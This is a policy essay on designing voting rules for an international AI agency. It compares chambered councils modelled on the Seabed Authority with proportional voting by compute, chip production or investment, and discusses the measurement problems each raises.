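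Even so, a shared veto does not help a government that wants to mine soon, because the Authority has not finished its rules for commercial mining and a veto can only delay them. Similarly, a government that feared strict limits on AI might join an agency in return for a shared veto, while one that wanted quick approval for its companies might prefer to license them itself.

### Which states belong in which group

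The Authority needs figures for consumption, investment and exports, but most errors in them don't change any country's vote. China consumes about 25 times as much of the four metals as Mexico, which is just above the 2% line, yet either would have one vote as a consumer. If the Authority overestimated China's consumption by a tenth, no votes would change. One table in its 2026 guide lists minor producers' share of the world's manganese output as 1,596.5%. A body with proportional votes would have had to correct that mistake before voting.

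How the Authority defines the groups matters much more. If it combined all four metals, only eight of its members would pass the 2% test for consumers or importers. It also includes states that pass for a single metal or product, so its list of potential consumer members has 28 names. Norway isn't one of the eight, but it accounts for 6.6% of the world's imports of nickel products and will take over Italy's seat for 2027.

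The agreement calls for the investor group to include four of the eight largest investors, but the Authority still uses a 1995 list of eighteen candidates. Before the 2026 election, it asked the states on the list for newer figures. Only three replied, so it left the list unchanged. South Korea has an investor seat, although it was not among the eight largest investors that the states agreed on in 1995.

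States that qualify for more than one interest group can also choose which to represent. China and India are on the lists for all four groups, but each may represent only one. China sits with the consumers and India with the investors. Each group nominates only as many candidates as it has seats, so members compete for seats before the Assembly votes, and they often agree to share them. For example, France and Germany will each lend their investor seat to the Netherlands for a year during their 2027–2030 terms.

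### A chambered AI council

Suppose an AI agency adopted the same voting rule for a council of 24:

| Chamber | Seats | Test for membership | Votes that block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute holders | 4 | Over 2% of the world's AI compute | 3 |
| Chip producers | 4 | Over 2% of world output of AI chips, or of an essential part or machine | 3 |
| Investors | 4 | Largest payments to the agency | 3 |
| States without large AI capacity | 12 | States that pass none of the other tests, elected by region | 7 |

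A proposal would need 16 votes if every member voted. The twelve states with large capacity or payments could pass a proposal only if at least six of the other twelve agreed. The other twelve would need at least two votes from each of the small chambers.

The United States would have one vote whether it held 65% or 75% of the world's compute, while under proportional voting an error of that size would shift ten percentage points of the vote. Near the 2% line, however, a small error could have a large effect. A country whose estimated share rose from 1.9% to 2.1% would gain only 0.2 percentage points of the vote under proportional voting, but under this system it could win a quarter of the votes in a chamber with a veto. Sharing seats among states close to the line, as the seabed investors do, would reduce the effect of such errors.

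Too few countries may have enough compute to fill a chamber reserved for its largest holders. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that all the countries outside the United States, China and the European Union together have about 5% of the world's AI compute, so at most two of those countries could pass the 2% test. If only the United States and China qualified, each would need the other's vote to block a decision through the chamber. If two more members joined them, the United States would need the votes of two of the other three to block one. The American government accepted similar terms for seabed minerals, where it had far less to lose.

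The United States might gain a more reliable veto through its allies. Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea could take three of the chip producers' seats and block proposals from there, while the United States sat with the compute holders. China might then want a chamber where it had allies too. China is already on the Seabed Authority's list of developing states, and the AI council would have to prevent it from claiming a similar place among the states without large AI capacity. The balance would also depend heavily on whether chip production meant fabrication, which would favour Taiwan if it could join, or design, which would favour the United States.

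The founders could give these groups seats without vetoes. According to Forethought, the vaccine partnership Gavi reserves five board seats each for developing countries and donors, and one each for civil society, vaccine makers and research institutes. It decides by majority if consensus fails. A similar arrangement would make the membership tests less important and could give AI companies a seat, but it would remove the vetoes that might persuade the states with the most compute to join. States with little AI could still object to reserving seats for any privileged group.

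The Seabed Authority's rule for mining plans would be a poor way to approve training runs. If the agency's technical staff recommended a run, two compute holders could prevent the council from rejecting it, even if the other 22 members thought it too dangerous. Prohibiting large runs unless the council approved them would remove that risk, but three members of any small chamber could then block a competitor's run for commercial reasons.

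## Measuring a country's compute

A chambered council would only need to know which countries have more than 2% of the world's AI compute. If votes were proportional to compute, the agency would need a figure for every member. Published figures vary widely, putting China's share anywhere from 0.5% to 18%. Most use data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI chips and data centres, so they differ mainly because they count different things.

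### Chips and computing power

The simplest measure is the number of chips a country has. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a database that estimates this number from customs records and production data. Customs records are useful because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report (何, 2026). China received about 18% of the AI chips supplied between 2022 and June 2026 but less than 10% of their computing power, according to *Chart of the Week*, a Banyan Hill investment newsletter that uses Epoch's data. The average chip sent to China was therefore about half as powerful as the average chip sent elsewhere.

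If votes depended on the number of chips a country has, it could gain votes by buying many weak ones. Nvidia designed its H20 to comply with American limits on exports to China, and Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million of them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that these had the computing power of only 224,000 H100s. An H20 would earn as many votes as Nvidia's B200, which is about seventeen times as powerful. Counting sites would be even cruder. It would give China more votes than the United States, because TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* lists 230 clusters of AI chips in China and 187 in the United States.

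H100-equivalents correct for this. Epoch AI compares chips by their peak rate of 8-bit operations, meaning arithmetic on numbers stored in eight binary digits. This leaves out memory and software. The H20 reads its memory unusually quickly, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 at running trained models. A unit based on how well chips run trained models could count China's H20s as 1.5 million H100-equivalents or more.

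American export law already has a measure of chip performance. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, eased its policy on sales to China of chips below two limits. One is on total processing performance, which is a chip's peak rate multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, and the other is on memory speed. BIS can use two limits because it only has to decide whether a chip qualifies. A voting formula needs a single number, so its drafters would have to decide how to weigh memory speed against processing performance.

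Chinese official figures use 16-bit operations instead. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports that a Chinese industry conference put the national total at 788×10¹⁸ operations per second in June 2025. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ of these per second, so the total is roughly 800,000 H100-equivalents. Tao also cites a forecast of 1,037×10¹⁸ for the end of that year. A reader of ChinaTalk's article cites a government speech that claimed 1,590×10¹⁸ for the same date, about 50% more. If votes depended on such totals, the agency would need to know which chips each total included and at what precision their operations were counted.

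### Electricity and training runs

Members could avoid converting between chips by counting the electrical power that AI data centres can draw. The world's AI chips were equivalent to more than 15 million H100s in January 2026 and needed over 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. That is about one megawatt for every 1,500 H100-equivalents. Suppose two countries each have 1.5 million H100-equivalents, but one has chips of average efficiency and the other's are twice as efficient. The first needs 1,000 megawatts and the second 500, so weighting votes by electrical power would give the country with less efficient chips twice as many votes.

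Power figures also include computing that is not for AI. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* forecasts that American data centres will reach 56 gigawatts by the end of 2026, and a good part of that is not for AI. An agency could count power only at AI sites, but its inspectors would then have to check what each building contained, and if they could do that, they could probably count the chips as well.

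Counting the operations used in training measures what a country does with its chips. If 100,000 H100s run for 100 days at 40% of their peak 16-bit rate, they perform about 3.5×10²⁶ operations. The same chips would add nothing to the total if they spent those 100 days answering users' questions. This measure rewards large training runs, and it is the closest match to an agency's rules if they limit the size of a run.

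A dashboard by Dror Poleg divides training compute by country, using Epoch's database of notable models. It adds up the estimated operations used to train the models published each year, and the United States and China account for nearly all of the total. If a model's developers are in more than one country, the dashboard splits the operations equally between those countries. A country whose researchers made a small contribution to an American model would therefore be credited with half the operations, even if the Americans supplied all the chips. Annual totals are also erratic, because a single very large model can change a country's share. The totals would also omit any model that a company trained but didn't publish.

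### Delivered, installed and planned chips

Epoch's customs estimate counts the chips that reached each country over a period. To work out the stock a country has at a given moment, an agency would have to add older chips and subtract any chips that had broken or that their owners had retired. Estimates often leave out this subtraction. ChinaTalk's figure for China, for example, makes no deduction for burnt-out chips. A delivered chip may also sit unused until its owner has a building and enough electricity for it.

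Whether a formula counts stock or new supply matters less for AI chips than for most equipment, because supply is growing so fast. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has multiplied by about 2.5 each year since 2024. If supply had always grown at that rate, the latest year would account for 60% of everything ever supplied. Even so, the United States received 72% of the computing power supplied since 2022 and 78% of what was supplied in the first half of 2026. A formula based on that half-year would give it six more percentage points of the vote than one based on the total since 2022.

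Planned chips make a far larger difference. TRG Datacenters, a data-centre company, credits the United States with 39.7 million H100-equivalents and the United Arab Emirates with 23.1 million. Together these are more than three times the 20 million that Epoch estimated for the whole world in early 2026, as ChinaTalk reports. TRG also gives the number of chips in some countries, which helps to explain the discrepancy:

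| Country | H100-equivalents | Chips | H100-equivalents per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 23,100,000 | 188,000 | 123 |
| Saudi Arabia | 7,200,000 | 54,000 | 133 |
| France | 2,400,000 | 989,000 | 2.4 |
| India | 1,200,000 | 493,000 | 2.4 |
| China | 400,000 | 629,000 | 0.6 |

A B200 has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, so no chip on sale comes near the Emirati or Saudi ratio. The computing power figures almost certainly include sites for which the data have no chip count. TRG took its figures from Epoch's data on AI clusters, and the Federal Reserve (2026), which uses the same kind of data, notes that they include clusters planned up to 2030. TRG most likely added planned sites to existing ones. France's ratio looks normal, but its total probably includes planned chips too. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the European Union has 5% of the world's compute,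 which would be about 1 million H100-equivalents, less than half of TRG's figure for France alone.

By contrast, these data undercount China's compute. The Federal Reserve treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds and leaves China out of its chart of planned clusters for lack of information. TRG's ranking gives China 0.5% of the total for its top ten countries and the UAE 29%. A treaty that used this ranking would give countries votes for announcing data centres and penalise those that did not disclose the ones they had already built. Counting only installed chips avoids this, provided the treaty defines when a chip is installed, for example when it first runs in a data centre.

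### Military and private chips

A measure of a country's compute has to include privately owned chips, because Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google alone had about a quarter. A formula that counted only government-owned chips would reward state ownership and leave out most of what an agency would want to regulate.

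Military chips are harder to account for. If they count toward a country's votes, its army has to reveal roughly how much compute it has, or the other members have to accept its word. If they don't, a government that moves chips from a civilian laboratory to a military one loses votes but keeps the computing power. Military and civilian chips are also hard to separate, since an army can rent chips from a commercial cloud company. One compromise would be to count military chips only where the government lets inspectors see them. Countries that kept their stocks secret would get no votes for them, and the agency would not have to guess their size.

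### Host, owner and user

The chips in one data centre can have links to three states. The host state is where the building stands, the owner's home state is where the company that owns the chips is headquartered, and the user's home state is where the company that rents them is headquartered. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a system's location does not necessarily determine who uses it, because many systems are available remotely through cloud services.

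ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, planned to use about 36,000 B200 chips in Malaysia. The legal owner and operator would be Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. At 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, the cluster would equal about 90,000 H100s. Malaysia would get the votes for it if the treaty counted chips by host country, and China would get them if it counted chips by the user's country.

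But The Standard's *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips, WSJ reports* notes that Aolani was operating only about $100 million of hardware when the plan became public, while the full cluster would cost over $2.5 billion. At the same price per chip, $100 million would buy about 1,400 chips. Whether planned chips counted would therefore matter as much as who got credit for them.

Three states could claim the compute at a site in Batam, Indonesia. The American company Oracle runs the site, and its tenants are probably Chinese, according to ChinaTalk. Indonesia would get the votes if compute were counted by host country, the United States if it were counted by owner, and China if it were counted by user.

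These examples are part of a large pool of rented compute. ChinaTalk's April 2026 estimate of the compute available to China shows how much depends on whether it counts:

| Source of the compute | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
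| Chips abroad that Chinese companies use remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

The first three rows, which cover chips inside China, add up to 1.8 million H100-equivalents, or about 9% of the world total. Including the fourth row brings China to 2.8 million, or 14%. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives Chinese companies just over 5%, counting the chips they own but excluding smuggled chips and those rented abroad.

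Later estimates put China's total compute much higher, but the rented portion at about the same size. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian trade report from ServerNews, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that China has access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents, about 1 million of them rented. In November 2026 ChinaTalk put the rented share at a fifth, down from more than a third in April. It used a new model for the later figure, so the change may partly reflect better methods.

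Smuggling makes the host count uncertain too. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The difference is more than 6% of the world's compute. Two countries' customs records may also differ on where a chip went. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. An agency that relied on Malaysia's records would give Malaysia votes for servers that are in China according to China's records.

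Counting by owner is probably the easiest of the three for most of the world's compute, because so few companies own it. The five largest owners publish accounts, and nobody disputes where they are headquartered. But ownership is a poor guide to who develops AI. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) notes that most frontier developers don't own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. This doesn't change the American total, since the owners and renters are mostly American, but it matters when a company rents abroad. An owner rule would also give the United States votes for American data centres abroad, whether or not the host states trusted it with those votes.

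The user rule comes closest to measuring who can build advanced AI, and governments have some experience with it. BIS (2026) confirmed that its licence requirement for advanced chips applies to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the chips go to a third country. In November 2026 it extended this approach to rented chips by requiring suppliers to get a licence before sending chips to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. The rule treats a data centre as potentially in violation if its operator won't answer questions about customers.

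An AI agency would need the same information from every cloud company and would struggle to get it. ChinaTalk asked the four major American providers what share of their computing served Chinese firms, and none would say. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes estimates of how much compute the leading developers use, but these cover a small group of companies. The treaty would also need to define a user. If a French bank uses an American developer's chatbot, and the chatbot runs on chips rented in Norway, the developer is the natural choice because it controls the model, but the bank is also using the chips.

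User counts can change without any chip moving. Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent in early November 2026, after American officials raised concerns. If Tencent had already been using the chips, China would have immediately lost the votes for them. The United States could reduce China's votes by tightening its rules on renting chips. It could use export controls to similar effect under a host or owner count, but more slowly, because China would keep the chips it already has.

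### The largest ship-owning nations

A similar dispute over ships reached the International Court of Justice. The convention of the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization, now the International Maritime Organization, reserved at least eight of the fourteen seats on its Maritime Safety Committee for "the largest ship-owning nations". At the first election, in January 1959, Liberia ranked third and Panama eighth by registered tonnage, but foreigners owned much of that tonnage.

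The organisation's Assembly voted on the countries one at a time. It rejected Liberia by 14 votes to 11 and Panama by 14 to 9, and gave their places to the countries ranked ninth and tenth. It then asked the Court whether it had formed the committee lawfully. The International Court of Justice's *Constitution of the Maritime Safety Committee of the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization* (1960) sets out what each side argued:

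| State | How to identify the largest ship-owning nations |
|---|---|
| Liberia, Panama and the United States | By registered tonnage alone |
| Norway | By registered tonnage, minus ships that foreigners own, plus ships that the country's nationals own under other flags |
| United Kingdom and Netherlands | By the Assembly's judgment of the real situation |

The Court decided by nine votes to five that only registered tonnage counted and that the committee was unlawful. It rejected the British and Dutch view because the guarantee of eight seats would mean little if the Assembly could decide which nations were the largest. Norway's method would have required establishing the nationality of everyone with a financial interest in each ship, which would be hard. The Court quoted the British delegate, who had himself called the nationality of shareholders an unnecessarily complicated test.

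The Court also looked at how the organisation used tonnage elsewhere. Registered tonnage had determined when the convention took effect and was the main basis for members' fees. Liberia was therefore expected to pay as a large shipping nation, even though the Assembly refused to treat it as one. Some states argued that a ship needed a "genuine link" with its country of registration, but the Court found this irrelevant once it had settled on registered tonnage.

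The opinion interpreted one phrase, so it doesn't bind the drafters of an AI treaty, who could choose any of the three rules. It does suggest that they should define the phrase they use. If a treaty gave seats to "the largest holders of compute" without defining the phrase, Malaysia and China could have the same argument about the chips in Malaysia that Liberia had with the shipping nations. A vote of the members would probably not resolve it fairly, because every member would know which answer gave it more votes.

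The Court's practical reasoning supports counting compute by the country that hosts it. The committee recommended safety rules and needed the cooperation of states with jurisdiction over a large part of the world's shipping. An agency that inspected data centres would likewise need the cooperation of the states where they were located. A host state can also send inspectors into a data centre or cut off its electricity, which gives it more control than Liberia has over a ship that may never visit Liberia.

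However, shipowners can easily change where a ship is registered. The six largest open registries, which accept foreign-owned ships, now account for about 60% of the world's fleet, according to the International Chamber of Shipping (2025), which represents shipowners. Liberia and Panama are the two largest. Moving a data centre is much harder than changing a ship's flag, but a company planning a new one can choose among many countries, and a state could gain votes by attracting it with cheap electricity.

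Norway's method would work better for AI chips than it did for shipping in 1960, because ships had many owners, while an agency could account for 71% of the world's AI compute by asking five companies where their chips are. It could then divide the votes for each site between the host state and the owner's home state, as Inmarsat did with calls between ship and shore. The remaining chips, which include most of those in China, would be harder to account for.

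## Measuring chip production and AI investment

No country makes an advanced AI chip by itself. Typically an American company designs the processor, a Taiwanese company manufactures it with Dutch machines, and a South Korean company supplies the memory. An agency that weighted votes by chip production would have to decide how much of each chip to credit to each country.

### The stages of production

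Designers use specialised software to lay out the billions of tiny switches on a processor. A factory then prints the design onto wafers, thin discs of silicon, and cuts them into chips. Lithography machines do the printing by projecting the pattern onto the wafer with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. Memory usually comes from separate factories. AI processors need a fast kind called high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked chips. In the packaging stage, a company joins the processor and memory into a single unit.

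| Stage | Leader for AI chips | Leader for all chips |
|---|---|---|
| Design | United States | United States (51%) |
| Production machines | Netherlands, for EUV lithography | United States (47%) |
| Fabrication | Taiwan | China (24%) |
| Memory | South Korea | South Korea |
| Packaging | Taiwan | China and Taiwan |

The percentages are from Evertiq's *Global semiconductor supply chain remains concentrated exposing bottlenecks* (2025). They may be a few years old, because its 10% figure for the American share of fabrication matches the one in the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024).

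The supply of AI chips is even more concentrated than the table suggests. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Nvidia supplies over 60% of the world's AI compute, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest.

China leads in fabrication overall because it has many factories for older and simpler chips. The OECD's *The chip landscape* gives China's capacity in September 2025 as 6.28 million wafers a month for chips that control electrical power, but only 0.39 million for advanced processors. Taiwan had 1.55 million for advanced processors and the United States 0.84 million. Votes based on total wafer capacity would reward China mostly for chips that have little to do with AI.

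Even the OECD's category of advanced processors is too broad. The industry labels chip generations in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. The category covers everything below 20 nanometres, while the best AI chips are below 6, so the United States has more than half of Taiwan's capacity on this measure although it makes few of the leading AI chips. Factories planned or under construction would raise the American figure to 1.46 million and Taiwan's to 2.02 million.

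### Wafers, value added and sales

Value added is what producers earn from sales minus what they pay for materials, energy and outside services. *Production Patterns of Knowledge- and Technology-Intensive Industries*, from the American government's science statistics centre (NCSES), gives each country's share of value added in the manufacture of all electronic components, including circuit boards.

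| | Share of wafer capacity (Evertiq) | Share of value added, 2024 (NCSES) |
|---|---|---|
| China | 24% | 29.5% |
| Taiwan | 18% | 22.5% |
| South Korea | 17% | 11.0% |
| Japan | 17% | 3.6% |
| United States | 10% | 19.0% |

Statisticians adjust wafer counts for wafer size but not for the value of the chips. Japan and South Korea have equal shares of wafer capacity, but South Korea has three times as much value added. The United States has the smallest share of wafer capacity in the table but ranks third by value added.

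A formula could also use chip sales by the country where the seller has its headquarters. LaRocca (2026) writes in *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition* that American companies made 53.4% of the world's chip sales in 2025. LaRocca works for the American industry's trade association, but the number is plausible because it includes chips that American companies design and others make. The American share of chip production could therefore be 10%, 19% or 53%, depending on the measure.

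Taiwan's share varies even more. Tung (2026) writes in *Taiwan at the Core* that Taiwan has over 78% of the market for foundries, the companies that make chips to other companies' designs. Tung is Taiwan's representative in Singapore and has a reason to stress Taiwan's importance. CRN Asia's *China could overtake Taiwan as world's biggest chip manufacturer by 2030* reports an estimate that Taiwan has only 23% of the world's foundry capacity. Much of the difference probably comes from price, since TSMC charges far more for a wafer of AI processors than a Chinese foundry does for a wafer of simple chips. Tung's figure may also include TSMC's factories abroad.

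Those foreign factories raise the same dispute as rented compute. TSMC and South Korea's Samsung are among the five companies that account for more than 90% of planned American capacity. Samsung and SK Hynix, another South Korean memory maker, also have factories in China. The OECD counts factories by location, so it attributes some of the South Korean companies' memory factories to China.

An agency would also need better data. The OECD notes that until recently the industry collected these figures for its own use and had little interest in comparing countries. Estimates of China's total differ widely. *China could be the world's top semiconductor foundry hub by 2030*, from Tom's Hardware, gives a projection of 10.1 million wafers a month for 2025, while *The Chip Landscape* (2025), a summary of the OECD's data, puts the total at 12–13 million.

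### The power to halt production

Suppose an American company sells an AI chip for $30,000, after paying $3,000 to a Taiwanese factory and $3,000 to a South Korean memory maker. The factory uses a Dutch lithography machine, and nobody else can do any of these four jobs. If the suppliers' own purchases are ignored, three ways of sharing the credit give very different results:

| What earns credit | United States | Taiwan | South Korea | Netherlands |
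|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value added | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Processors fabricated | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Ability to stop production | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The Netherlands has a zero share of value added because the factory bought the machine in an earlier year. In the last row, each country has a Banzhaf index of one quarter because production needs all four countries, just as a unanimous vote needs every member.

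Market shares understate how hard chip suppliers are to replace. The OECD finds that a factory built for power chips can't switch to advanced processors or memory, so China's many factories could not make up for the loss of Taiwan's. A supplier's power to halt production also depends on the time frame. If TSMC stopped work, the supply of new AI chips would run out within months, but if ASML stopped selling machines, existing factories could keep running and the main effect would be on factories not yet built.

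Blocking EUV exports has limited effect, even over many years. ASML has never been able to sell EUV machines to China, yet ChinaTalk estimated in April 2026 that China had domestically made AI chips equivalent to about 900,000 H100s. The Netherlands can more easily keep a country from making the most advanced chips than from making AI chips at all.

The power to stop chip production would be hard to turn into a percentage of the votes, because a country either has it or doesn't. A veto or a founder's seat, like those in Forethought's plan, would fit better.

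### Taiwan's votes

If votes depended on fabricating leading AI chips and Taiwan joined as a separate member, Taiwan would have nearly all the votes. The United States would be unlikely to accept that, and China might refuse to join any agency that admitted Taiwan on the same terms as a state. Several voting or membership rules could avoid these problems, but all have drawbacks.

The treaty could leave Taiwan out and divide the votes among the rest. Measured by value added, China's share would rise from 29.5% to 38% and the American share from 19% to about 25%. But if only leading AI chips counted, so little production would remain that one new factory might decide who had a majority. Taiwan would also have no say over rules that could cost it much of its most valuable business.

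China might claim Taiwan's production as its own. Together they account for 52% of value added, so China would have a majority of the votes partly because of factories its government doesn't control. The United States would almost certainly reject this.

The agency could also credit each chip to the country of the company that designed it. That would avoid the question of Taiwan's status, but it would transfer most of the votes to the United States and give countries no credit for fabricating chips.

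Finally, the treaty could admit economies instead of states, so that Taiwan could join as Chinese Taipei, as it has in the World Trade Organization. The OECD and NCSES already list Taiwan separately, so statistics would not be an obstacle. The founders could cap Taiwan's votes, but a cap low enough to satisfy China would remove most of the link between votes and production. Taiwan's position is a strong reason not to use fabrication as the main measure.

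### Private AI investment

Investment figures are easier to find, and they put the United States much further ahead. Stanford HAI gives these totals for private AI investment in 2025:

| Country | Billions of dollars | Share of the world total |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 285.9 | 82.9% |
| China | 12.4 | 3.6% |
| United Kingdom | 5.9 | 1.7% |
| France | 4.4 | 1.3% |
| Canada | 4.3 | 1.2% |
| India | 4.1 | 1.2% |
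| Germany | 3.9 | 1.1% |
| South Korea | 1.8 | 0.5% |
| Japan | 1.1 | 0.3% |

The totals cover venture capital and similar funding for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. They reflect little of the chip supply chain. South Korea has half a percent of the investment, and neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands is among the top fifteen countries.

A few large deals can change the shares considerably. OpenAI raised $40 billion in one round in 2025, more than three times the total for all Chinese companies that year. The shares also depend on the period measured. American companies received 23 times as much investment as Chinese ones in 2025, but less than six times as much from 2013 to 2025 ($757 billion against $132 billion). China would therefore get a much larger share of the votes if they were based on the longer period.

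### State funds, data centres and foreign money

The private figures leave out much of China's spending. Its government invests through guidance funds, which are meant to earn a return while supporting official priorities. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, more than all the private AI investment China attracted from 2013 to 2025. The American government awarded about $20.4 billion in AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, according to Stanford HAI. The two sums aren't strictly comparable, because guidance funds buy stakes in companies while contracts pay for services. But any measure that left out public money would understate China's share.

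Including announced funds, however, would overstate investment. In March 2025 China announced a $138 billion state fund for AI and other technologies. If all of it counted at once, China would get credit for eleven times its private AI investment that year before the fund had spent anything.

The private figures also omit what cloud companies spend from their own revenue. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital investment in 2025, according to the Financial Times. That is more than all private AI investment worldwide, although some of it had nothing to do with AI. Adding the whole sum to the American total would raise the American share from 83% to 92%, but a fair comparison would also include spending by Chinese cloud companies.

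LaRocca writes that chips account for more than half of capital spending on AI data centres, so a formula that allocated votes by this spending would largely reward buying compute. If the formula also counted compute, a country would get credit for the same chips twice. Private investment can also overlap with capital spending. When OpenAI raises money from investors and pays it to Oracle for computing, and Oracle uses it to buy chips, the same dollars can appear in both totals.

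Foreign investment makes it unclear which country the money should count towards. Investors in the Stargate project, which plans to spend between $100 billion and $500 billion on American data centres by 2029, include Japan's SoftBank and the Emirati investment company MGX. The United States would get all the votes for their money if investment were counted by location, but Japan and the United Arab Emirates would get some of those votes if it were counted by investor.

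The choice matters even more for countries that receive American money. Microsoft has pledged $17.5 billion for AI infrastructure in India. If the whole pledge counted for India in 2025, India's total would rise from $4.1 billion to $21.6 billion, well above China's private investment. If it counted for the United States, India would gain no votes for data centres on its territory.

### Spending at home and paying the agency

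Existing bodies usually count money toward a member's votes only if the member contributes it to the common project, as at Intelsat and EuroHPC. A state gets no EuroHPC votes for what private companies spend on a gigafactory within its borders.

The International Seabed Authority's investor seats are a partial exception, because a state can qualify for one through what its companies spend on their own mining projects. But investing more brings no extra votes, so these seats are some precedent for giving AI investors a seat, but not for giving the United States 83% of the votes.

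Paying an agency would also be far cheaper than investing in AI at home. A yearly budget of $1 billion would be 0.3% of the world's private AI investment in 2025. If votes were proportional to payments, France could get 30% of them for $300 million, even though it attracted 1.3% of private investment. A rich state with almost no AI companies could do the same. The founders could prevent this by capping each state's payments.

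## Estimated vote shares under different formulas

Published data allow rough estimates of vote shares based on compute, chip production or private AI investment. If votes depended on payments to an AI agency, nobody could predict the shares until governments said what they would pay. The vote shares and Banzhaf indices below are original calculations from the published data, and nobody appears to have proposed these exact formulas.

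| | Compute, to July 2025 | Chip value added, 2024 | Private AI investment, 2025 | Equal blend of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 74.0% | 19.0% | 82.9% | 58.6% |
| China | 14.0% | 29.5% | 3.6% | 15.7% |
| European Union | 4.8% | 7.2%* | 4.0%* | 5.3% |
| Taiwan | 1.0%* | 22.5% | 0.2%* | 7.9% |
| Japan | 1.0%* | 3.6% | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| South Korea | 1.0%* | 11.0% | 0.5% | 4.2% |
| Gulf states | 1.0%* | 0.0%* | 1.0%* | 0.7% |
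| Rest of the world | 3.2%* | 7.2%* | 7.5%* | 6.0% |

An asterisk marks an assumption. The compute figures come from Haag (2025), *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies*, a US Federal Reserve note. They leave 7.2% for everyone outside the United States, China and the European Union, and there is no reliable way to divide that share. *United States Anchors the Field* (2025), a blog post, lists 51,184 H100-equivalents for Japan and 25,985 for Taiwan, but it seems to mix planned sites with existing ones. The table therefore assumes 1% each for Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states.

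The chip column uses the NCSES shares of value added in electronic components and splits the unallocated 14.4% equally between the EU and the rest of the world. The investment column uses Stanford HAI figures, which give France and Germany a combined 2.4%, and adds 1.6% for the other EU members. None of the American or Chinese figures is assumed.

The United States has a majority when votes are weighted by compute, investment or the blend, but less than a fifth of the votes when they are weighted by chip value added. In the blend, it loses its majority only if chip production counts for more than about 48% of the formula. Taiwan's status affects the blend less than a formula based on chips alone. Under the blend without Taiwan, the United States would have 61% of the votes and China 19%. If China claimed Taiwan's share, China would have 24%.

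With a two-thirds threshold, the blend gives only the United States a veto. The United States needs another 8 percentage points to pass a proposal, which could come from China alone or from the EU and South Korea together. Taiwan alone would fall just short. If the EU, the Gulf states and the rest each count as one member, the Banzhaf index (how often a member's vote is decisive) is 65% for the United States and 9% for China.

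Founders could also base votes on an existing index that combines several measures of countries' AI capacity. This would spread votes much more evenly. Haag lists scores for nine countries. If only those nine voted, in proportion to their scores on Stanford's AI vibrancy index, the United States would have 28% of the votes and China 16%. On the IMF's AI preparedness index, they would have 12.5% and 10.4%, compared with 11.1% each under equal voting. The IMF index measures how ready a country is for AI, which has little to do with how many chips it has.

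### Three quarters of the compute

The compute figures, rounded to match the estimate by Abecassis and colleagues, are 75% for the United States, 15% for China and 10% for everyone else. MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a bank newsletter, gives nearly the same split but cites Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve, so it probably reuses the same data rather than providing independent support.

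Suppose the remaining 10% belongs to ten states with 1% each, and everyone votes in proportion to compute. The result then depends on the threshold:

| Share of votes needed | Who can pass a proposal | Who has a veto |
|---|---|---|
| Over 50%, up to 75% | The United States alone | The United States |
| Over 75%, up to 85% | The United States with China, or with enough of the others | The United States |
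| Over 85%, up to 90% | The United States with China | The United States and China |
| Over 90% | The United States with China and some of the others | The United States and China |

At a threshold of half or two thirds, the other eleven members' votes cannot affect the outcome. At 80%, the United States needs another 5 percentage points, which it can get from China or from any five of the small states. If the EU voted as one member with 5%, it could also supply those points alone.

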